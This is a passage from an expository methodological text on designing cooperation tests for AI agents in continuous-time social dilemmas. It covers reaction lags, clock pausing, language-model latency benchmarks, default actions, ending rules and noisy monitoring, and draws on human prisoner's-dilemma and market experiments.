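Two AI tests that both pause while the models think can still be very different games. Suppose one test uses a ten-step grid and waits at each step for both agents' moves. A defector then always has at least a tenth of the match before the partner can respond. The other test stops the clock whenever an agent changes its action and lets the partner respond before the clock restarts, so a defector gains nothing if the partner responds in kind. People entered immediately under the first kind of pause and waited until almost exactly the best moment under the second. The claim that AI agents would differ in the same way is an inference, because none of the AI studies described so far ran one dilemma under both schemes.

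The two schemes also measure different things. A time freeze removes the profit from a surprise defection, so a high cooperation score shows that the agents can find a good outcome and trust each other to stay there, but not that they would resist temptation. On a coarse grid, an agent can profit from a surprise defection, and a low score may only reflect how large that profit is.

A freeze is harder to build for the prisoner's dilemma than for market entry. Entry is final, so a match needs at most one freeze. In a prisoner's dilemma, the partner's response is a change of action that calls for another freeze, so two agents could keep responding to each other forever with the clock stopped. One solution is to allow a single response per freeze and then let the game run for a short, fixed time. A designer should report that time because it is the shortest possible lag before the next change.

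Language models also act only when a program asks them to, whereas people can press a key at any moment. A designer could ask each agent to choose an action and say how long it will keep that action if nothing changes, then ask again after every change. Calford considered having people commit in advance to an entry time and a response delay, but rejected the idea partly because it would have restricted their strategies and partly because he wanted them to watch the game as it happened. The restriction matters less for a language model that is asked again after each event.

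If the game keeps running while an agent thinks, thinking time adds to the agent's lag. *GameWorld* (2026), a set of 34 browser games, can pause the game while a model answers, because otherwise a slow model would face a harder situation by the time it acts, and its score would mix the quality of its decisions with its speed. That is a good reason to pause single-player games. In a social dilemma, however, one agent's speed also affects the other's incentives, since a slow agent is more profitable to betray. Pausing hides this effect, which will matter if the agents later interact in real time.

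Whether the game should wait while an agent thinks depends on where the agents will work. Calford's blog post contrasts high-frequency trading, where lags last a fraction of a second, with haggling over a house, where an answer may take days. An agent that needs 20 seconds to think is far too slow for that kind of trading. In the house negotiation, its thinking time hardly matters compared with how often the two sides exchange offers.

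### What live clocks do to language models

Since 2025, several groups have tested language models in games that continue while the model thinks. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three such games, called the Real-Time Reasoning Gym. They measured time in tokens, the fragments of text a model produces one after another, so that results would not depend on the hardware. An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 when the game advanced every 32,000 tokens, but 0.05 when it advanced every 4,000. Another agent ran two models in parallel, one that planned and one that used the unfinished plan to choose moves in time. Its score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58.

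Pausing the game while an agent thinks can change which model does better. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced RealtimeBench, which has 180 tasks in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. It compared GPT-6.1 Sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, which picks from a list of options in about half a second. GPT-6.1 Sol did better in five of the six types when the games were paused. When they kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100, compared with 13.51 for Jev. *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a two-player war game, where reasoning models led in turn-based play and faster models did better in real time.

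Part of the performance lost on a live clock comes from slow servers rather than long thought. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026; a different benchmark, despite the name) separated the two causes on 50 web and game tasks. Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of tasks when the clock paused, 14% when it ran, and 30% on a simulated clock that advanced one second for every 64 tokens, whatever the server's speed. Faster servers would therefore recover some of the loss but leave most of it. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the AI agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds.

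More thinking doesn't reliably help either. *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tested three models at three levels of reasoning effort on 36 tasks in the video game League of Legends. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra took 7.47 seconds per request, made 44 decisions per task and completed 25% of tasks. At high effort, it took 16.67 seconds per request, had time for only 27 decisions per task and completed 16.7% of tasks.

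Training on a running clock helps. Schneider and colleagues found that a model trained in games that waited lost almost all its reward on a fast clock. They also trained versions on running clocks, gradually increasing the speed and showing the model each new game state while it was still reasoning. In Snake, this raised the reward on the fastest clock from 0.02 to 0.85 for the kinds of task used in training. In a social dilemma, an agent that sees new events while reasoning could notice a betrayal before finishing its current answer, which would shorten its reaction lag.

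These benchmarks mostly test skill. The cooking game in Wen and colleagues' set pairs the agent with a scripted partner that shares its goal. In LOLPlay's "cooperation" tasks, the agent has to help a computer-controlled ally, and no model completed any of them. The war game is zero-sum, so the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. An agent can't earn more by betraying a cooperative partner in any of these games. The results show how slowly language models act and how much that hurts their performance, but they don't show how cooperation changes when the game doesn't wait for the agent.

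*Four Bridges* (2026), a test of deception in a game with several agents, is closer to a social dilemma. Its agents don't take turns in a fixed order, so slower models get fewer turns and their proposals arrive later. Comparing models therefore can't separate the effect of speed from that of strategic disposition, a limitation the paper acknowledges. A cooperation test would have the same problem if the game kept running while agents were thinking.

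### Converting thinking time into a reaction lag

Dividing an agent's latency (the time it takes to answer a request) by the length of the match gives a first estimate of τ, and so of how large the problem could be. The table gives this estimate for latencies that Yu and Pan and colleagues measured. It also gives the median mutual cooperation rate that the cutoff formula from the previous section predicts for people with the same lag, with x at 18 and y at 4.

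| Model and setting | Mean latency | τ in a 60-second match | Predicted cooperation, if human | Match length for τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (Pan and colleagues) | 0.52 s | 0.009 | 96% | 52 s |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash, low effort (Yu) | 2.81 s | 0.05 | 80% | 4 min 41 s |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort (Yu) | 7.47 s | 0.12 | 47% | 12 min 27 s |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort (Yu) | 16.67 s | 0.28 | 0% | 27 min 47 s |
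| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium effort (Pan and colleagues) | 18.97 s | 0.32 | 0% | 31 min 37 s |

If GPT-6 Astra behaved as people do, changing its reasoning effort from low to high would move the median pair from cooperating for nearly half the match to not cooperating at all, because the longer lag would make defection more profitable. A researcher could easily conclude instead that more reasoning makes the model selfish. To separate the two effects, a designer can pause the real clock, impose lags of 0.12 and 0.28 in simulated time, and test both low and high effort at each lag.

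Latency needs to be measured in the test itself rather than taken from the table, because servers, prompts and tasks all affect it. At medium effort, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 11.44 seconds in Yu's tests and 18.97 seconds in Pan and colleagues'. In Yu's tests, it was slightly faster at high effort than at medium.

Dividing latency by match length also understates the lag. Suppose an agent sends a new request as soon as it has answered the last one, and its partner defects while a request is pending. The agent has to finish that answer, which is based on the old situation, before it can observe the defection, and then needs another full request to respond. If the defection comes at a random moment, the lag averages about one and a half times the latency. For GPT-6 Astra at low effort that is 11.2 seconds, which lowers the prediction from 47% to 21% and raises the match length needed for a lag of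 0.01 to nearly 19 minutes. Pan and colleagues distinguish latency from "action age", which runs from when an agent observes the game to when its action takes effect. Action age still leaves out the time before the agent observes a partner's move, so the reaction lag should run from the partner's switch to the agent's response.

Slow agents also take longer to start cooperating, a delay the formula leaves out. Suppose both agents start on defection and need 7.47 seconds per answer. If one switches to cooperation in its first answer, the other can respond only in its second, about 15 seconds into the one-minute match. People usually reached mutual cooperation in about three seconds.

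Lengthening the match solves both problems, provided the total stakes stay the same, but a 28-minute match is expensive to run many times. Simulating time costs less. *OmniGameArena* (2026) pauses its games while a model answers, then adds the measured latency back before the action takes effect. It leaves out models whose timings include network delays or queues, because adding those delays would penalise a model for its connection. With the latency added back, players in a competitive game completed about 18 actions each instead of about 42, and low-scoring draws became common.

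A token clock such as Tang and colleagues' makes the lag independent of the server, but it can leave an agent little room to reason. At 64 tokens per second, an agent with a lag of 0.01 in a 60-second match, or 0.6 seconds, could spend only 38 tokens on each response. Comparing models on such a clock may also be unfair, as Wen and colleagues point out, because different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

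On either kind of running clock, an agent partly chooses its own lag. An agent that thinks carefully about whether to punish a defection gives the defector more time to profit. Two agents in the same match can also have very different lags, and a player's temptation to defect depends on its partner's lag. With x at 18 and y at 4, a fast agent facing GPT-6 Astra at high effort would gain by defecting at any time in the last 39 seconds of the minute, if its partner would otherwise cooperate to the end. A slow agent facing Jev would gain only in the last 1.2 seconds. If the fast agent defects more, this may be due more to its greater opportunity than to a weaker tendency to cooperate. Pairing each model with partners of equal speed, at several speeds, would make the comparison fairer.

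### When no answer counts as an action

A game that doesn't wait for an agent needs a default action while the agent thinks. RealtimeBench repeats the last control, so Mario keeps running towards an enemy while the model decides whether to jump. In Wen and colleagues' games, the snake keeps its direction and the cook stands idle. Such defaults affect how skilful an agent looks in these video games, but in a social dilemma they can also make a slow agent look cooperative or hostile when it has made no decision.

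If an agent's last action stays in force while it thinks, an agent that needs 16.67 seconds for each answer and always chooses to defect, but starts on cooperation, will appear to cooperate for the first 28% of a one-minute match. An equally slow agent that always chooses to cooperate, but starts on defection, will appear to cooperate for only 72% of the match. The delay also distorts how agents respond to each other. An agent that was cooperating when its partner defected will continue to cooperate until it has its next answer, which makes it look forgiving, while one that was defecting when its partner began to cooperate will continue to defect and look vindictive.

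Other agents can misread a delay too. In Nishimoto and colleagues' experiment, one agent that had been told of a five-second delay still wrote of its partner, "They didn't retaliate against my defection, which indicates patience", and then chose to defect.

Defaulting to "do nothing" instead of the last action isn't neutral either, because what doing nothing means depends on the game. In a public-goods game it means not contributing, which is defection, while in the orchard game Commons Harvest it means leaving the apples on the trees, which is cooperation. A model that often misses its deadline would therefore look selfish in the first game and restrained in the second.

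Randomizing the starting actions, as Friedman and Oprea did with people, is a simple way to check how much the default affects the score. Researchers should report results separately for agents that started on cooperation and on defection. A large gap between the two groups suggests that much of the score comes from the default. The average alone can mislead. Two agents that never answer in time make no choices and keep their starting actions for the whole match. Random starts will put both on cooperation in a quarter of matches, so their average mutual cooperation rate will be 25%.

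It also helps to run such a silent agent on purpose, along with one that answers at random after a realistic delay. Their scores show how much apparent cooperation the timing rules produce by themselves, and a model's score means little unless it differs clearly from both.

Finally, the software should log when each agent observed the game, when it answered, when the action took effect, and whether the answer was valid. Researchers can use these records to calculate how much of each match an agent spent on an action it chose after seeing its partner's current one. They can also count missed chances, such as a partner's offer to cooperate that began and ended while the agent was still thinking. Counting these separately from offers the agent saw and ignored helps researchers avoid mistaking a slow agent for an uncooperative one.

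## Choosing how the game ends and how often it is repeated

Some of the AI tests compared earlier announce the last round in advance, and others end at random. A match's horizon is its length and whether players know when it will end. Economists call a known end deterministic and a random one stochastic. In short games played in rounds, people cooperate more when the end is random, but in continuous time they can cooperate more when it is known.

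### Known and random endings in continuous time

In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (2015), Bigoni, Casari and colleagues had 240 people, mostly students at the University of Bologna, play a prisoner's dilemma in matches of about 20 or 60 seconds. Two cooperators earned 1 point each per second, and two defectors earned nothing. A lone defector earned 2 points per second while the partner lost 2. The software updated every 0.16 seconds, fast enough to feel continuous. Players chose their own starting action, whereas Friedman and Oprea's software had picked it at random.

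Each session had 24 people and 23 matches, so everyone met everyone else exactly once. The screen showed the time left in matches with a known end. When the end was random, each update had a 0.8% chance of ending a short match and a 0.27% chance of ending a long one. Players read in the instructions that a match might last less than a second or several minutes.

The table covers all 23 matches. The first two columns of figures show how much of a match each player spent cooperating. The last two show the mutual cooperation rate, which comes from the *Supplement to “Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time”* (2015).

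| Length and ending | Individual, mean | Individual, median | Mutual, mean | Mutual, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds, known | 63.3% | 79.2% | 55.7% | 70.0% |
| 20 seconds on average, random | 52.3% | 47.0% | 44.7% | 28.3% |
| 60 seconds, known | 65.5% | 84.0% | 61.3% | 79.1% |
| 60 seconds on average, random | 66.9% | 84.8% | 60.8% | 76.9% |

Whether the end was known or random made no detectable difference to cooperation in long matches. In short matches, a random end lowered the median cooperation rate by 32 percentage points and the mean by 11. In long matches with a known end, the median rate from the 13th match on was 91%, within the range Friedman and Oprea reported for their 60-second matches.

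Weak incentives can't explain the low cooperation in short matches with a random end. If players take a second to react, a grim trigger strategy can support cooperation with these payoffs when matches are expected to last more than two seconds, and these averaged 20 seconds. Bigoni and colleagues also point out that none of the equilibrium theories they considered predicts more cooperation with a known end than with a random one.

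### The opposite pattern in rounds

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, made the same comparison in games played in rounds, with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, a roll of a four-sided die decided after each round whether the match went on. In the other half, matches had a fixed length equal to the average length of matches ended by the die. The table gives cooperation rates from the fourth match on, for matches of four rounds.

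| Round | Random end, four rounds on average | Fixed end, four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 2 | 40.8% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 38.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 34.6% | 10.6% |

The gap in cooperation was already there in the first round, when both groups could expect the same number of rounds. With a fixed end, people also learned to defect. In two-round matches, cooperation fell from 20% in the first match to 7% in the tenth. Dal Bó saw no such decline in matches that ended by a die roll.

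One plausible explanation for the difference between the two clocks is that a known end puts more of the match at risk when play is divided into rounds. In a four-round match, nobody can punish a defection in the last round, which is a quarter of the match, and backward reasoning puts the earlier rounds at risk too. In continuous time, a defection is safe from punishment only if it comes so late that the partner has no time to react. Removing the known end therefore protects a lot of cooperation in the four-round match but very little in continuous time, where the drawbacks of a random end can outweigh the benefit.

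This explanation is an inference from two separate experiments. Bigoni and colleagues did not run any matches in rounds, and their payoffs and players differed from Dal Bó's. Bigoni and colleagues also mention an experiment by Normann and Wallace in which the ending rule made no significant difference, but people there played 22 rounds before the different rules took effect. So the ending may matter mainly in short matches, whether a test uses rounds or continuous time.

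### Why random lengths slow down learning

In the first six matches, between 25% and 41% of the players in Bologna used strategies that amount to permanent defection, depending on the treatment. By the last five matches, that share had fallen to between 1% and 7% in three of the four treatments, but was still 15% in short matches with a random end. Players in all four treatments moved towards conditional cooperation, and Bigoni and colleagues set out to explain why they did so more slowly in the short random matches.

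Suppose one player always defects and the partner cooperates until betrayed. In the short random matches, which lasted 20 seconds on average, partners took about 1.6 seconds to respond to a defector, who earned about 3.2 points in that time and nothing afterwards. Two conditional cooperators each earn one point per second, so defecting against a conditional cooperator earns more only if the match ends within 3.2 seconds. No match ends that early when all of them last 20 seconds, but about 15% of random matches do when the average is 20 seconds, and about 5% when it is 60. A player in a short random session can expect three or four such matches out of 23, and in each of them defection looks like the better strategy.

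To measure the effect, Bigoni and colleagues calculated π, the average number of points a defector earns per second against a conditional cooperator. If partners take κ seconds to respond and every match lasts T seconds, π is 2κ/T. When match lengths are random, some matches end before the partner responds. The defector earns the full 2 points per second in those matches, which raises the average. With known lengths, π is 0.06 in long matches and 0.14 in short ones. With random lengths, it is 0.21 in long matches and 0.48 in short ones.

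These values have a simple interpretation. A conditional cooperator earns 1 per second with another cooperator and loses π against a defector. A defector earns π against a cooperator and nothing against another defector. If p is the chance that the partner is a conditional cooperator, cooperating is the better choice when

p − (1 − p)π ≥ pπ, which simplifies to p ≥ π.

By this measure, a player needs only a 6% chance of meeting a cooperator in long matches of known length, but a 48% chance in short matches of random length.

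Bigoni and colleagues' statistical model of whether a player will cooperate supports the account. Players in short random matches were much less likely to cooperate than players in long known ones, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the model included each player's past earnings per second when cooperating and when defecting. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because a player who has met many cooperators will have earned more by cooperating, and may cooperate again simply because the group is cooperative.

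The account also assumes that people judge a match by what they earned per second. Bigoni and colleagues paid participants for total points, and by that measure a random end hardly changes the comparison between defecting and cooperating. Against a conditional cooperator, a defector can expect about 3.1 points from a short match with a random end and 2.8 from one with a known end, compared with about 20 for cooperating in either. The 48% threshold arises only if a player gives a two-second match as much weight as a one-minute match. An AI agent that learns from total reward might not make this mistake, although varying match lengths would still make its totals noisier.

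A random end makes match lengths both variable and unpredictable. To separate the two effects, Bigoni and colleagues ran a fifth treatment that reused the lengths from the short random matches but announced each one beforehand. Players started by cooperating 77.9% of the time, compared with 65.9% when the same lengths were not announced, and they did so more often when the announced match was longer.

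When match lengths varied but were announced, cooperation averaged 57.1%, between the 52.3% for short random matches and the 63.3% for short known ones. Bigoni and colleagues conclude that unpredictability reduced cooperation more than variability did. Starting actions support this, but the averages are less clear. Announcing the lengths closed just under half of the gap in the raw averages, and about 60% of it after adjusting for differences between the players. With only two sessions per treatment, the exact split between the two effects is uncertain.

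### How experience changes the end of a match

Players who know when a match will end often defect shortly before. Players in Bologna learned to wait longer before defecting. The table shows the average number of seconds left in the match when a pair's mutual cooperation broke down for good. It excludes pairs that never reached mutual cooperation and pairs that kept it until the end.

| Matches | 60 seconds, known end | 20 seconds, known end |
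|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 17.7 | 7.4 |
| 7–12 | 11.5 | 5.3 |
| 13–18 | 11.4 | 4.1 |
| 19–23 | 7.1 | 3.8 |

Reactions also became somewhat faster with practice, but the shift remained after Bigoni and colleagues controlled for reaction time.

In games played in rounds, experience eventually has the opposite effect and leads people to defect sooner. Five earlier experiments had seemed to disagree about this. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed them and ran a new experiment with 20 to 30 matches per session. They found that people learn two things at different speeds.

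First, people learn to use cutoff strategies, which Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies. Early on, many players switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. In games of eight or more rounds, fewer than half of the players' first matches fitted a cutoff strategy, but by the last match more than three quarters did in all but one treatment. This reduces stray defections early in a match, so average cooperation can rise even if nobody plans to cooperate for longer. Second, people learn to defect before their partner does. In the new experiment's most cooperative treatment, the most common round for a first defection moved about one round earlier with every ten matches, excluding pairs that failed to cooperate in round one.

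Because these changes have opposite effects, the conclusions drawn from a test can depend on when it stops. In that treatment, which had eight rounds and a modest temptation to defect, average cooperation first rose and then fell. First-round cooperation approached 90% while cooperation near the end collapsed. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each player and simulated 1,000 matches. In the simulations, first-round cooperation declined slowly and remained high for a long time.

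The evidence from Bologna may therefore cover only the first stage. The average of 17.7 seconds before the end probably includes pairs whose cooperation collapsed by accident mid-match, and fewer such accidents would bring the average closer to the end. If planned defections came earlier by one reaction lag every ten matches, they would shift by only two or three seconds in 23 matches, and the larger effect of fewer accidents could easily hide that shift. Bigoni and colleagues say their data could fit several explanations, including a gradual move towards cooperating for the whole match.

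Embrey and colleagues also tested why longer games produce more cooperation. A common explanation is that people can't reason backwards through many rounds. Their alternative resembles the threshold p ≥ π. Rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 per round and mutual defection 0. Let g be the extra gain from betraying a cooperator, ℓ the loss from being betrayed, and H the number of rounds. A grim trigger then does better than constant defection if the chance that the partner also plays grim trigger is above

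ℓ/(H − 1 + ℓ − g).

More rounds lower this threshold because a successful pair earns more, while a player whose partner defects from the start still loses only one round's worth. The new experiment combined hard or easy payoffs with four or eight rounds. The calculated threshold was 85% for the hard four-round game, where first-round cooperation settled near 20%, and 19% for the easy eight-round game, where it settled near 90%. The threshold was about 40% for both the hard eight-round and easy four-round games, and cooperation was similar in the two, mostly between 40% and 60%. A designer who lengthens a match therefore also makes cooperation less risky, and should calculate by how much before concluding that the agents are more cooperative.

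### Very long play

Players also gain experience within a match. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, had 72 people play 1,200 four-second rounds, changing partners after every 400. Players acted as firms in groups of two or three and chose how much to produce. Cooperating meant keeping output low, since low output by everyone kept the price high. The players didn't know how output determined profit, but after every round they saw what each firm had produced and earned.

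In pairs, each firm could choose an output from 0.1 to 6. Joint profit was highest when both chose 0.1, and production earned no profit when both chose 6. At an output of 3 each, neither firm could gain by changing its output alone. Median output was 4.54 in the first 50 rounds, so the players looked highly competitive. It fell to 0.57 in the second block of 400 rounds and 0.28 in the third. Earlier experiments of this kind had usually stopped after 40 to 60 rounds, too early to show this decline.

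At first, players tended to copy the most profitable firm. All firms sell at the same price, so the most profitable firm is usually the one producing the most, and copying it drives everyone's output up. Later, players mostly matched what their partner had just done. Matching rewards restraint and punishes expansion because the partner soon does the same. Even experienced pairs increased output near the end of a block, and they started more cautiously with each new partner.

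Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in a comment also titled *From Imitation to Collusion*, found a similar decline for pairs with a different demand curve. But only three of their six pairs settled on the cooperative output, while the other three stayed near the point where neither firm gains by changing output alone. Almost no pair was therefore close to the median.

Knowing more about the payoffs can make it harder for players to learn to cooperate. In *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017) ran a similar game for 600 rounds of eight seconds, with 18 pairs in each of two treatments. One group saw only actions and earnings. The other also saw a curve showing what any other action would have earned them in the last round, given their partner's action. Lower actions were more cooperative, and the selfish equilibrium was at 3. Over the last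 300 rounds, the average action was 1.23 without the curve and 2.62 with it. Median earnings over those rounds were €9.56 without the curve and €6.01 with it.

Huck and colleagues argue that the curve draws players' attention to the best reply to their partner's last action. Playing that reply brings reasonable earnings, so they have little reason to stop. Players without the curve begin by copying the more successful partner, which works so badly that they look for something else. Showing AI agents their missed earnings after every round could have the same effect, but this is not yet known. Many AI tests already describe the payoffs in full, so the agents start with more information than either group of players had.

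It is hard to say how many rounds an AI agent would need to match this experience. *Learning through period and physical time* (Backhaus, Huck and colleagues, 2023) found that people's learning in such games depends on elapsed time as well as the number of rounds. If a game pauses while an agent thinks, elapsed time may not affect the agent's learning.

### Endings and repetition in a test

A good test of AI agents would try both known and random endings at each of at least two match lengths, while keeping the payoffs and reaction lag the same. If agents cooperate under only one kind of ending, a test that uses a single kind would be misleading. Another version, in which match lengths vary but are announced beforehand, would show whether agents respond to the uncertainty or to the short matches themselves.

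The designer should draw the random lengths once and reuse them for every agent. The average of 23 random lengths with an expected value of 20 seconds will typically be off by about four seconds, which is enough to affect a comparison between agents. In Bologna, the short random matches averaged 22.6 seconds and the long ones 68.3. Agents also shouldn't be able to predict when a match will end from something else, such as a known limit on the number of requests.

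When match lengths are random, the way a designer averages the scores can change the result. Suppose a pair always takes three seconds to reach mutual cooperation and then cooperates until the match ends. It scores 0% in a two-second match and 95% in a one-minute match. The average over the two matches is 47.5%, but the pair cooperated for 92% of the total time. Reporting both figures avoids confusing a slow start with unwillingness to cooperate.

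A test should report the first match separately from later, settled matches, because the first shows how an agent behaves before it has any experience of the game and the later ones show how it behaves after gaining experience. The designer should plot cooperation against match number and keep running matches until it levels off. Even a flat average can hide the two opposing changes that Embrey and colleagues found, so the plot should show the first and last parts of a match separately.

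Repeating matches gives an agent experience only if it retains something from earlier matches. A language model that starts each match with an empty record retains nothing, and neither does a reinforcement-learning agent that has stopped learning and keeps no memory. Running a hundred matches with such an agent gives a more precise estimate of its first-match behaviour but doesn't show how it would learn. If slow learning held back cooperation in Bologna's short matches with random endings, any effect of the ending on these agents must have another cause, because they don't learn between matches. Researchers should report exactly what agents keep (full transcripts, a summary, total earnings, earnings per second or updated weights) and whether they can recognise earlier partners.

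A defection just before a known end is weak evidence about an agent's general disposition. In Embrey and colleagues' easy eight-round game, nearly all experienced players cooperated in the first round, but few did in the last. Researchers can run the same agent in matches that end at random but have a similar average length. If it no longer defects late, it was responding to the known end. Late defections still matter if the agent will work in relationships with a fixed end date, such as a contract that won't be renewed.

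Cooperating to the end doesn't prove much either on a live clock, where a slow agent may simply have answered too late to defect.

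## Choosing how clearly and how soon agents see each other's actions

In the experiments described so far, players saw exactly what their partners did, which economists call perfect monitoring. Under imperfect monitoring, players see only a noisy signal of their partners' actions. For example, a worker sees the team's output but not how hard a colleague tried, and a firm sees the market price but not how much its rival produced. A low price may mean that the rival has broken an understanding to limit output, or only that demand was weak.

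Reacting faster can make cooperation harder to sustain when players see only a noisy signal of each other's actions. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) distinguishes three changes: a lower interest rate, which makes future earnings count for more, a shorter period before players can change their actions, and a shorter wait for information. All three have the same effect when monitoring is perfect, but their effects differ when the signal is noisy.

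### Why fast reactions cause false alarms

A market game in *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2019) shows how this happens. Two firms each produce 3 or 4 units per period. The expected price is 12 minus total output: 6 if both produce 3, 5 if only one produces 4, and 4 if both produce 4. Each firm earns 2 points if both produce 3 and nothing if both produce 4. If only one produces 4, it earns 4 points and the other loses 1. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma in which producing 3 is cooperation. The firms see only the price, which includes a random shock with a standard deviation of 1.3.

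Suppose each firm cooperates until the price falls below 5 and then defects for good. In any one period, two cooperating firms have a 22% chance of seeing such a price. If they can change output every period, a false alarm will soon end their cooperation. If they must keep their output fixed for two or three periods, they can look at the average price instead, in which the shocks partly cancel out. But a defector then earns extra profit for two or three periods before its partner can respond.

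| Output fixed for | False alarm at each decision | At least one false alarm in six periods | Gain from one defection | Expected loss from punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 22% | 78% | 2 points | 1.68 points |
| 2 periods | 14% | 36% | 4 points | 4.04 points |
| 3 periods | 9% | 17% | 6 points | 5.54 points |

The last column is calculated as follows. Let Δ be the number of periods for which output stays fixed, δ the chance that the match continues to the next decision (0.90, 0.82 or 0.74 in this game), and G the chance that two cooperators avoid a false alarm. Cooperation then earns each firm an expected 2Δ/(1 − δG) points. Defecting lowers a firm's chance of avoiding punishment from G to 50%, so it loses δ(G − 0.5) times that value in expected future points.

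Defecting pays when output stays fixed for one period, because false alarms have already destroyed most of the value of cooperating. It also pays at three periods, because the defector profits for so long. At two periods, defecting earns slightly less than cooperating. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo calculated that no cutoff price can support cooperation at one or three periods, while any cutoff between about 4.76 and 5.06 works at two.

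Their game is a simple version of a 2007 model by Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz, who showed that very quick adjustment makes cooperation impossible in a range of noisy markets. Speeding up slow adjustment helps cooperation, so cooperation should be easiest at an intermediate speed.

Firms that can act every period cannot solve the problem by waiting for a second low price before punishing, because each firm would then know that the other will ignore one low price, which makes defecting more attractive. A rule that fixes output for two periods avoids this because it also binds the defector.

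### Fixed actions and chat in the laboratory

Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo ran this game with 288 people at Tilburg University. Each person played seven matches with different partners. The matches ended at random, with an expected length of 10 to 11.5 periods. In half the sessions, partners could chat freely for two minutes before each match.

| Output fixed for | Cooperation, no chat | Cooperation, chat | Initial cooperation, chat | Chats with threats | Chats about leniency |
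|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 27.7% | 70.1% | 2.9 periods | 39.9% | 18.5% |
| 2 periods | 24.1% | 73.9% | 5.9 periods | 20.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 periods | 22.9% | 66.0% | 3.1 periods | 19.0% | 4.8% |

Initial cooperation is how long both players cooperated before either defected. Without chat, it was close to zero in every version, and how long output stayed fixed had no significant effect on cooperation. These results don't refute the theory, because mutual defection is an equilibrium in all three versions. The players may have failed to settle on the cooperative equilibrium.

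Chat almost tripled cooperation. With chat, initial cooperation also peaked as predicted, lasting about twice as long at two periods as at one or three. The evidence for this peak is much weaker than the evidence for chat's effect. By chance, matches with chat averaged about 17 periods in the two-period sessions and 10 to 12 in the others, so cooperation had more time to last in the two-period sessions. After adjusting for match length, the difference in initial cooperation between one and two periods was no longer statistically significant, but cooperation over the whole match was 11 to 13 percentage points higher at two periods. A small effect is not surprising when the punishment outweighs the gain from defecting by only 0.04 points.

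Players' messages suggest that many of them understood the problem. They brought up leniency, a willingness to wait for more evidence before punishing, most often where they could react fastest and false alarms were most common. One player wrote, "if you get a loss its the shock not me". Pairs that discussed leniency cooperated for longer at one and two periods but not at three. This is only a correlation, since more cooperative people may also be more inclined to talk about leniency.

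Chat also produced high cooperation in the two versions where, in theory, selfish players can't sustain it, so it did more than help players choose between equilibria. Players may have felt bound by their promises, or trusted each other enough to ignore a bad price.

### Showing a noisy signal late

Fixing output for longer gives each firm more evidence per decision, but it also prevents a defector from stopping early. An experiment can separate these effects by delaying only the players' information and leaving them free to act at any time. The working paper *Cooperative Institutions* (Evdokimov and Rahman, 2014) reports such an experiment with 248 students at the University of Minnesota.

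Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma in periods of 0.15 seconds. In each period, two cooperators earned 15 points each and two defectors 2 each, while a lone defector earned 20 and the partner nothing. Matches ended at random after an average of 700 periods, or 105 seconds. Players saw a line that moved up or down one unit each period, instead of their partner's actions or their own earnings. The line had a 75% chance of moving up if both players cooperated and a 50% chance otherwise. Some pairs saw the line move live, and others saw its movements only at the end of each 15-second block of 100 periods.

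In theory, delay should help a lot. With a live signal, a player who defects for one period gains 5 points and raises the chance of a bad signal by 25 percentage points. To deter this, a bad signal must lower the player's future earnings by 20 points. But two cooperators also get a bad signal in a quarter of all periods, so punishments lower each player's earnings by an average of 5 points per period, leaving at most 10 of the 15 points. This limit applies to public equilibria, in which players respond only to signals they both see.

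If signals arrive in pairs and players punish only when both are bad, two cooperators face a one-in-16 chance of punishment, and a single defection doubles it to one in eight. To outweigh the 5 points gained by defecting, the punishment must take away 80 points. Since cooperators are punished by mistake once in every 16 blocks on average, they lose 5 points per block, or 2.5 per period. Economists call such plans block strategies. In a block of T signals, where players punish only if all T are bad, patient players lose only about 5/T points per period. Each defection in a block doubles the chance of punishment but adds at most 5 points to the gain, so a punishment that deters one defection deters any number.

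Punishing only when every signal is bad is impractical for long blocks because the signals are almost never all bad. Evdokimov and Rahman calculate that even with 20 signals per block, matches would have to last more than 1,000 years on average for the threat to work. They describe a more practical rule, which is to punish when more than half of the signals are bad. That rule is still too lenient to deter defection with the payoffs and match lengths in this experiment, but a stricter cutoff works. Suppose both players defect for good after any block with more than 36 bad signals out of 100. A player who defects for a whole block will almost always trigger the punishment, while two cooperators will trigger it by accident in only about one block in 200 and can each expect about 14.6 points per period.

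In the experiment, players with a live signal cooperated about 56% of the time. Delay lowered cooperation by 10 percentage points and earnings by 1.25 points per period. Delay also reduced earnings in an earlier pilot with 66 people and different settings.

Evdokimov and Rahman also let some pairs announce their plans. Before each block, players stated how often they would cooperate and how they would respond to a high or low signal. The announcements raised cooperation by 11 points. They were much narrower than free chat, which may be one reason they helped less than chat did in Tilburg. Players mostly kept their word, promising to cooperate 63% of the time and doing so 69%.

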